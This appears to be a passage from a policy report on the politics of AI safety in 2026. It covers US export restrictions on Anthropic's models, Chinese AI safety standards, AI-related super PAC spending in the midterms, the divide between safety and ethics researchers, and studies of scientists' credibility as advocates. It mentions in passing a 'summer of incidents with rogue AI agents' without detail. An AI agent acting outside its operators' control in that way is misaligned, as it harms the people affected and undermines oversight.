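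As a safety measure, the order was poorly suited to its stated purpose. If a trick could unlock Fable's hacking abilities, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. Most affected foreigners were ordinary customers, and some worked at Anthropic. A defender could answer that export law was the quickest tool available. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and had to withdraw the models from everyone, which is roughly what a safety regulator would have done with a dangerous product. But a safety regulator would normally have to explain its reasons. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

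On 26 June the government let selected American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

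These commitments are a gain for safety, and the threat may produce more. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary review that President Trump set up on 2 June. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month at the government's request. But a promise one company makes to end a dispute does not bind its competitors, and a government that can act by private letter can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

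America's allies mostly saw the order as a warning about depending on American technology. The European Union had won an offer of access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who called the risks "a shared challenge, not one confined to a single jurisdiction or company". At that week's G7 summit, the United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). French President Macron said his country would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and Indian Prime Minister Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access. More than 170 technology executives signed a letter warning that the order took the best tools away from people defending computers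 while China was advancing.

The order also interfered with safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that shutting out foreigners also shuts out foreign safety institutes, which weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. This is the episode's clearest case of rivalry harming safety, because these testers were looking for the kind of flaw that had worried Washington.

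The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese developer promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. Models take much longer than a day to train, so the order can have changed little except the advertising, but it did give competitors a good argument. Anthropic's own paper had recommended spreading American AI abroad so that other countries would not turn to China's.

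In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, sees no clearly better choice between loose and strict controls. Controls that are too loose let adversaries obtain dangerous technology, while those that are too strict encourage foreigners to develop their own, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites.

### What "AI safety" means in Chinese

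When 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI in December 2024, the Chinese text used a single word, *anquan* (安全), where the English version had "safety and security". The China Media Project examined what the word covers in an official standard published three months later. The standard lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Some of the risks would be familiar in any country. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. In sample questions that accompany the standard, calls for human rights are presented as a possible threat to state power.

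Ten of the 17 companies helped draft the standard. The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named none and instead praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. A model can therefore pass a Chinese safety test partly because it censors well.

Graylin and Rosenwasser make a popular reply to the race argument, that China already reviews AI services before release. They note that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025, which shows that an industry can move fast under compulsory review. But Chinese officials were checking for political content as well as danger, so the total is weak evidence of how carefully anyone tested whether these models could help with weapons or lead to loss of control.

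Chinese concern about AI's dangers seems to be growing. The Carnegie Endowment found that officials had begun to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination, and China's new safety association is part of that change. In July 2026, Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on exporting their open models. Beijing was weighing security risk as well as the need to keep Chinese models competitive. If China and the United States both restrict their best models, they share a worry about who might use them, though each also worries about the other.

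### Suspicion, and cooperation that went on anyway

Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, makes a milder version of the Chinese complaint in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026). She says American talk of safety has become "increasingly fused with national security considerations", and warns against letting security become a means of exclusion. She adds that outside controls are speeding up China's efforts to develop its own technology. Transformer reports a more practical complaint from a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai. The United States had just published an AI plan that began by announcing a race for "global dominance", and the participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

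That is evidence of the harm Qian describes, since it concerns Chinese advocates of safety rather than officials who want more chips, but it is only one person's account. Other signs of hardening have more than one explanation. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests it no longer wants to depend on American suppliers, but Anthropic notes that China's big programmes to build its own chips began years before the controls. Chinese officials also have an obvious reason to say the controls are futile or unfair.

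The controls have not stopped cooperation. The scientists' dialogues, the Singapore research agenda and the work with Chinese companies on safety frameworks all began or continued after October 2022. The two governments proposed their alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, only three months after the order against Anthropic. There might have been more cooperation without the controls, though nobody can measure how much. But the alert system would only require each side to warn the other when something goes wrong, so Beijing can join it without accepting that American chip policy has anything to do with safety.

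## What party politics and alliances have gained and cost AI safety

In the 2026 US midterm elections, people worried about AI spent tens of millions of dollars to elect politicians who would regulate it. Companies and investors who wanted less regulation had started spending first. These elections are the best test so far of openly political safety work, but Democrats did so well across the country that it is hard to tell what the money achieved.

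### The groups and their money

Most of the money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The first large AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says the network was modelled on a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured rules it disliked and reward allies in both parties.

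Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants binding rules for frontier companies and tries to win over both parties through two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved. Anthropic barred the use of its gift for elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million without that condition. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because a network whose lobbying is already funded can put more of its other donations into campaigns. Anyone who suspects Anthropic of seeking rules that suit it will suspect Public First of the same.

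Two smaller groups supported regulation more combatively. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls the groups "AI populists" because they care more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. They mainly attack candidates, and want Democrats to be known as the party that stands up to AI companies. This conflicts with the non-partisanship that some safety advocates recommend.

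By 6 November, groups that favoured regulation had spent $44.4 million and the industry's side $27.9 million. Stan cites another tracker that puts the total higher, at $79 million across 68 seats. Either way, few people would have predicted a year earlier that the industry would be outspent.

Leading the Future's donors had begun to pull back before the vote. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the group raised nothing in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin think the group also misjudged the public, which wanted regulation even more after a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents. If so, some of safety campaigners' apparent success was a reaction to those incidents.

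### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. One of the candidates, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, the spending for and against Bores made up 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

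Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Public First had spent heavily and failed to elect its candidate, but the industry also gained little, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future may have cared more about scaring other politicians than about the seat. Legislators who saw that writing an AI law brought $8 million of hostile advertising might avoid the subject. Lasher's later position suggests that he was not frightened, but he is only one politician, and nobody can count the bills that others decided not to write. After the primary, the industry itself became more cautious. At the end of October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

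### Candidates' results

Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that they won control of Congress. That swing matters for reading the results of both AI networks. The table counts the candidates whom Gage names, leaving out the safe seats where Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money:

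| Network | Party of candidate | Candidates | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Democratic | 4 | 4 |
| Public First | Republican | 5 | 1 |
| Leading the Future | Democratic | 1 | 1 |
| Leading the Future | Republican | 3 | 0 |

Party evidently mattered much more than AI money. The Democrats won all five of their races and the Republicans won one of eight, whichever network supported them. The networks took unusual sides in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer.

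Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record on paper, since all 11 of their targets lost. Those 11 targets were ten candidates, because both groups targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a terrible year for their party. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat in Los Angeles, so the national swing cannot explain his defeat, but one race is too few to show that the advertising caused it.

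Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco is also hard to attribute to the swing, because Republicans had no real chance there. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and in October Public First gave $3 million to a group supporting him. But he was also a well-known state senator and might have won without that money.

Even so, writing safety laws did not end Wiener's career, and other politicians will have noticed. Leading the Future had also drifted from its original purpose by October, when it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether any of this will produce a law.

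The clearest setback was among Republicans. Public First wanted champions in both parties, and most of the Republicans it backed will not be in Congress. They probably lost because they were Republicans, but a Republican deciding whether to take up AI safety in 2028 may still conclude that the issue didn't help them. A better test of whether the groups' support helps would compare candidates in similar districts with and without it, preferably in a year without a large swing.

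### Why 56% and 1% can both be right

According to Gage, 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. A week after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said in a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

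These polls used different kinds of question. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, but can usually name only one as the issue that decided their vote. Suppose 56 out of 100 voters say that data centres were a major factor. If 55 of them cared more about prices or President Trump, only one would choose AI when allowed a single answer. A list of issues also reminds people of some they might not have mentioned unprompted.

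The topics also differed, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run it. Many voters blame data centres for their electricity bills, but in a poll that allows only one answer, someone angry about those bills would probably choose the cost of living. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this point about an October poll in which 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. The article argues that anger about data centres was part of the anger about prices, but concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. That may be because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so the issue did less to set Democrats apart.

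In local ballots across ten states, the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of 47 measures by Lundry's count in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), or 40 of 41 by a count that several news outlets used. That side averaged 76% of the vote when the ballot included the words "data center" and 64% when it did not. Lundry compared these votes with surveys and 145 polls, and concluded that the election had been about affordability and that data centres were the part of it voters could see.

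Safety campaigners should therefore be careful about claiming a mandate. None of the three figures, 56%, 46 out of 47 and 1%, measures how many people want the government to test frontier models. The respondents behind the 1% figure were also dissatisfied with the industry. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The public would probably support a politician who regulates AI, but few voters seem likely to choose her for that reason alone.

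### Has AI safety become partisan?

By the 2026 midterms, AI safety had not divided Congress along party lines. Newsweek scored every member on AI policy from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster, based on their votes and public statements. Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

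Even if the parties' average scores are close, each party may contain both enthusiasts and sceptics, and politicians can easily speak in favour of safety before they have to vote on a strict law. Earlier research on state legislatures found that both parties accepted transparency rules but were more likely to divide over stronger ones. The scorecard is still good evidence that a Republican can support AI safety without breaking with the party.

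Newsweek also found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had been AI boosters. It did not report what share of the winning Republicans were boosters, so this is weak evidence that boosting AI lost them their seats. If 87% of all House Republicans were boosters, boosters would have lost at about the same rate as non-boosters.

Voters in the two parties disagree less about data centres than their representatives do. Opposition rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In the last week of October, 52% of the likely voters in the *National Pre-election Study* (2026) said new data centres were bad for the country, and 26% said they were good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters did not want a data centre in their area, though they still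 voted for Republicans. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the webinar that there was little difference between the parties in places that voted to restrict data centres.

But Democrats have gained more from the issue. CBS News reports that most voters who opposed data centres chose Democrats. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for Climate Power, a campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. The group has an interest in that result, but the direction fits the other evidence.

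An issue can become partisan in this way even while voters mostly agree about it. Campaigns and groups aligned with the Democrats spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent in total. President Trump wrote in August that communities should refuse data centres only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Republicans who hear about AI mainly from Democrats' advertisements may react against the message, as some seem to have done on climate change.

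So far, though, several Republicans have moved towards the voters' position. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas became more sceptical of data centres before losing his seat. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the power lines that data centres need, but the bill failed and he lost his election. AI safety is more likely to stay out of party conflict if people keep treating it as separate from data centres, but some of the movement's possible allies would like to join the two.

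### What allies want in return

People who want to slow AI down have a reason to ally with opponents of data centres, since frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power, but most of those opponents object to electricity bills, water use and noise. A company could meet many of those objections by paying for its own power and building somewhere remote, without making its models any safer. A local ban may also just move the data centre to another state or country, where American regulators would find it harder to inspect. AI safety campaigners who join these protests would gain numbers and energy, but they would be asked to oppose data centres in general, including those that store hospital records or stream films.

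Unions share the safety movement's distrust of AI companies and its wish for government oversight. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told the webinar that young union members in Michigan worried about borrowing money and spending years to learn a trade, only for AI to take the jobs. They would want retraining or limits on layoffs in return for their support, and Mamo admitted that his side did not yet have good answers. The two movements' aims can conflict, because a model that reliably does what its owner asks is a success for alignment research but also a better replacement for a worker. Unions and safety groups can campaign together for testing or slower development, but unions have less reason to support a law that speeds up the release of models once they pass their tests.

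Populists on the left ask safety advocates to treat AI companies as opponents. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic". That goal is awkward for Public First, because Anthropic funds its non-profit arm, and in principle for Guardrails, which takes donations from people who work in AI. The two networks wanted many of the same laws in 2026, so they could ignore this conflict. That will be harder if Anthropic supports a federal bill that the populists consider too weak.

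On the right, many people distrust large technology companies for other reasons, including surveillance and what they see as censorship of conservatives. These voters helped defeat data centres in local ballots, but most still voted for Republican candidates. Public First hoped that Republicans who shared these worries would do well in 2026, but Gage judges that they did not. A movement that wants these allies will have to avoid sounding like part of the Democratic campaign, but populists on the left want it to join that campaign.

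One way round this is to agree on a single demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, who hosts the right-wing programme *War Room*; Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. None of them had to accept the others' politics. But such a statement postpones the hard choices. Its signatories would probably disagree about who should enforce the ban and what counts as public support.

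Religious groups bring moral authority and members in both parties, but they also have their own concerns. In its 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican insists that only human beings can be morally responsible and objects to presenting a machine as a person. Most safety advocates would be happy to keep people responsible for decisions. But some also think future AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and an ally who finds that idea offensive may ask them to drop it.

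### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are divided, although they would seem to be natural allies because they study the same technology and often criticise the same companies. The split became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed, but other researchers objected that the letter drew attention away from present harms.

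The finding that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field comes from Roytburg and Miller's attempt to measure this split. They started with all 102,329 papers from their twelve conferences. From surveys of both fields they drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that contained at least one, and had a language model remove those that weren't about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper with only safety keywords scored 1, a paper with only ethics keywords scored 0, and a paper with both scored something in between. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

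Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together and counted how many links stayed within one camp. Among safety researchers' collaborations, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers' collaborations, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. Both figures are lower than the overall 83.1% because a collaboration between the camps counts against each camp's figure but only once in the total. These percentages imply that about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one camp if researchers had chosen co-authors at random. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the authors' camp labels 1,000 times and found that the real network was more divided than chance would explain.

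The gap is therefore real, but the method exaggerates how complete it is. The network covers only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. The three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration they cover was between people classed as either safety or ethics. Half of these authors used both vocabularies, so the study must have either left them out or assigned them to a side. Co-authorship also misses links between researchers who use each other's work but never write a paper together, and the study did not count citations, journal papers or preprints.

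One of Roytburg and Miller's more alarming conclusions, that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few individuals, is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, and that figure falls to zero once the 100 best-connected people are removed. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, and removing 100 people again reduced the figure to zero. Most research networks have a few very busy members. The study also did not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, such as translation and speech recognition, so its results cannot be used to distinguish hostility from ordinary specialisation.

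In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that the idea of two camps is part of the problem. They note that the supposed opponents both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, both want strong regulation, and support many of the same proposals. There are also far more than two positions. People disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether companies should release their models openly, and how much power the companies should have, and someone's view on one of these questions is a poor guide to their views on the others.

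They acknowledge real differences between the two camps. Most people in the safety camp think developers will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while most in the ethics camp consider this very unlikely. If the danger is negligible, money spent on it is wasted, even if the camps are on good terms. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers often want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers put more weight on people who are already badly off.

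The network study doesn't contradict this argument, because people can agree without working together. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social than intellectual, and the large number of authors who use both vocabularies supports this view. Bristow and colleagues worry that party politics could make the two camps real. They explain that when people's opinions line up on every issue, it becomes easier to stereotype opponents and harder to hear anyone with an unusual combination of views. In 2024 they noted that both the left and the right included people who took the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismissed it, so the dispute had not yet divided along party lines.

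They recommend that people publicly say when they agree with the other camp, because listeners trust a "surprising validator" more than a predictable one. They also suggest testing disputed claims, such as whether the two fields really compete for money. Some ethics researchers will cooperate only if safety advocates first admit that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful, whether or not the danger is real. This is a much smaller concession than the other allies want. Safety researchers can make it without changing policy, supporting a party, or giving up their belief that the danger is real.

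## Whether advocacy and self-interest cost researchers public trust

Some ethics researchers distrust talk of extinction because it may help companies sell AI. Members of the public can reason the same way. They usually cannot test a model themselves, so when they hear a warning, they have to judge the speaker's motives as well as the danger.

### Why the same warning can persuade or fail

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, she would expect 100 to be dangerous and 900 safe. A neutral expert correctly warns about 80% of the dangerous models and mistakenly warns about 10% of the safe ones. That makes 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so 47% of the expert's warnings are correct. The listener should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to 47% when she hears one.

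Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous. Someone who gains by warning, such as a campaigner who raises money from it, might warn about 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones. Of the resulting 630 warnings, only 90 would be correct, or 14%. Someone who loses by warning, such as an employee who risks her job, might warn about only 40% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones. Of her 58 warnings, 40 would be correct, or 69%.

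| Source | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |

The campaigner misses fewer dangers than anyone else, but raises the alarm so often that each warning carries little information. About five independent warnings of this kind would move the listener as far as one from the neutral expert. Five heads of AI companies with the same interest are not independent, so even five warnings from them might not be enough. The employee in the last column has the opposite problem. She fears for her job and often keeps quiet about real dangers, so her silence is less reassuring than the expert's.

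People disagree about which row a speaker belongs in. David Sacks treats Dario Amodei as someone who gains from alarm, because strict rules might burden Anthropic's competitors. Someone who thinks frightening customers costs Anthropic sales would put him in the last row. The same warning from Amodei would leave a listener who shares Sacks's view at 14% and the other listener at 69%, and both would have reasoned correctly from their assumptions.

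A listener who thought the two descriptions of Amodei equally likely would end up at only 19%. Because people who gain from alarm give far more warnings, her suspicion that he is one of them would rise from 50% to 92%. A warning can therefore make someone a little more worried about AI and much less trusting of the person who gave it.

These rates are invented, and a speaker who gains from alarm may be sincere. But real listeners seem to take motives into account. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that people trust a speaker less if they think he is serving his own interests, and may trust him more if he speaks against those interests. It also cites a finding that people trust university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones. A safety researcher paid by a company therefore probably starts with less public trust, whether or not the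 money has biased her findings.

University scientists also face suspicion. *There is not one public*, a study of how Americans judge scientists, cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of US adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

### Scientists who advocate policies

In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues invented a scientist called Dave Wilson. Jacobs explains in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* that 1,235 Americans read a short biography that presented Wilson as either a climate scientist or a television weather forecaster. Each then read one of six Facebook posts. The mildest reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. Another described the risks of climate change, a third discussed the pros and cons of two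 policies, and a fourth urged action without saying what kind. The fifth called for limits on power plants' emissions, and the sixth called for more nuclear power plants.

Only the call for nuclear plants lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the loss as slight. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not fall. Just over half of Americans in a 2014 poll opposed building nuclear plants, so the policy's unpopularity may explain the result. Kotcher and his colleagues also suggest that readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power.

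The experiment tested only gentle advocacy. One of Kotcher's co-authors points out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that participants rated every post as more scientific than political, and that none was openly partisan. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned colleagues not to take it as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

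Beall and colleagues, who included Kotcher, then tested other subjects on 2,453 Americans. Each participant read a newspaper opinion piece by a scientist. Some versions only described a danger, while others added a mild proposal or a controversial one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was compulsory flu shots every year. The table shows how far each proposal moved the scientist's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with information alone:

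| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Only the four results with an asterisk are statistically significant. Three are gains, so advocating a policy helped the scientist more often than it hurt. The one loss came from a proposal to make people do something to their own bodies. On this evidence, an AI researcher who calls for companies to report incidents probably risks little, while one who calls for a ban on a product people use every day might risk more.

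### Scientists who protest

Studies of scientists who join protests have had conflicting results. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The article mentioned either no scientist, an environmental scientist who endorsed the protest, or one who took part in it. Readers trusted the scientist who took part about as much as the one who only endorsed the protest, and their trust in environmental scientists generally was much the same in all three cases. The scientist's involvement also did not increase support for the protesters' policy.

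Protest somewhat reduced scientists' credibility in two experiments reported in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 491 Americans read about a scientist who attended rallies and another who explained research to the public. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, but agreed with both about equally. In the second, 636 Americans read about a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking trains and another who only taught and did research. They rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10 and the other scientist's at 8.15. They also trusted the whole research field less after reading about the activist, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.52.

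Thürmer and colleagues note that earlier experiments on activism did not include a scientist who stayed out of activism altogether. That may explain why Dablander and colleagues found no loss for the individual scientist. It does not explain why the two groups' findings differ on trust in the field as a whole, because Dablander and colleagues also measured trust in environmental scientists among people whose article mentioned no scientist.

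The design of the newer experiments may be part of the reason. Every participant read about both scientists, which invited a comparison. In the first experiment, the activist said that there was no "strong divide" between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to be a "neutral expert". Participants were therefore judging scientists who announced their politics, which many real scientists who attend a rally would not do. Still, the losses in the second experiment were larger among people who leaned right or had little trust in science, which matters for campaigners who want to persuade sceptics.

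### When a journal endorsed a candidate

Supporting a candidate more clearly reduces trust. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, largely because of Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 US adults the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new page design.

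Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant below roughly 80% of the others. Trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Zhang then offered everyone articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the page design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

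The journal gained very little in return. Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge rose by 0.11 standard deviations, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate. Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed someone. We would expect this from the discounting example, because the surprised supporters had learned the most about the source.

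Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists as a group. *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, in The Conversation, describes an earlier experiment on journals' 2020 endorsements in which trust in science fell, most of all among conservatives. How long such effects last is unknown, because Zhang questioned people only once, minutes after they read about the endorsement.

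Zhang thinks his result and Kotcher's are compatible because telling people how to vote is a stronger form of advocacy than recommending a policy. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Zhang's concerned a famous journal and a real, bitterly fought election, while Kotcher's concerned an invented man's Facebook post. No experiment described here compared a policy recommendation with an endorsement from the same source.

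*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* advises safety organisations not to endorse candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself. Zhang's experiment supports the rule but casts doubt on the exception, because *Nature* lost trust even though it based its endorsement on science and the pandemic. The experiments do not address the essay's other worry, that researchers lose trust by airing opinions on unrelated subjects such as zoning. No one tested whether a group can avoid the damage by backing candidates in both parties, as Public First tried to do in 2026.

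### What people in 68 countries want from scientists

Most people do not object in principle to scientists taking part in politics. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale of 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. 23% of people disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About another quarter had no view either way.

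People who trusted scientists more were also more likely to want them involved in policy. This does not mean that advocacy builds trust, since people who already trust scientists have a reason to want their advice, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. A general question also lets people imagine a scientist who agrees with them.

Support for scientists' involvement in policy debates varies with people's politics, at least in some countries. Thürmer and colleagues cite an American survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part. Across the 68 countries, conservatives and people on the right supported this less than others did.

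Of four goals for science, people gave military technology the lowest priority, and those who thought scientists put too much effort into it trusted scientists less. If the same is true of AI, researchers who present safety as a way to stay ahead of a rival such as China may lose some people's trust. But this is only a correlation, and people in many African and Asian countries wanted military research to have a high priority.

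### Whose warnings about AI people believe

Findings about climate scientists may not carry over to AI. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists*, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that opinions of them were less politically divided. AI researchers therefore have less goodwill to lose, but both parties are more likely to listen to them, an advantage they could lose by endorsing one party's candidate.

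Governments may not be more convincing than researchers. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports that 31% of 1,501 American adults surveyed in November 2025 said they trusted information from the US government, compared with 37% for AI searches and 51% for local television news. These figures concern information in general, and someone who distrusts the government about most things might still believe its warning about a dangerous model, particularly if the government had been promoting AI until then.

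Neither survey shows whether people would believe a given warning more if it came from a scientist, an official or a company. The most direct test is an experiment that Meijuan Zhang ran in China in April 2026, described in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Each of 635 adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about a risk from AI, attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after. The published description gives no results. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could detect a moderate difference between two sources but would probably miss a small one.

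The best American evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026, in which separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about the dangers of AI. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

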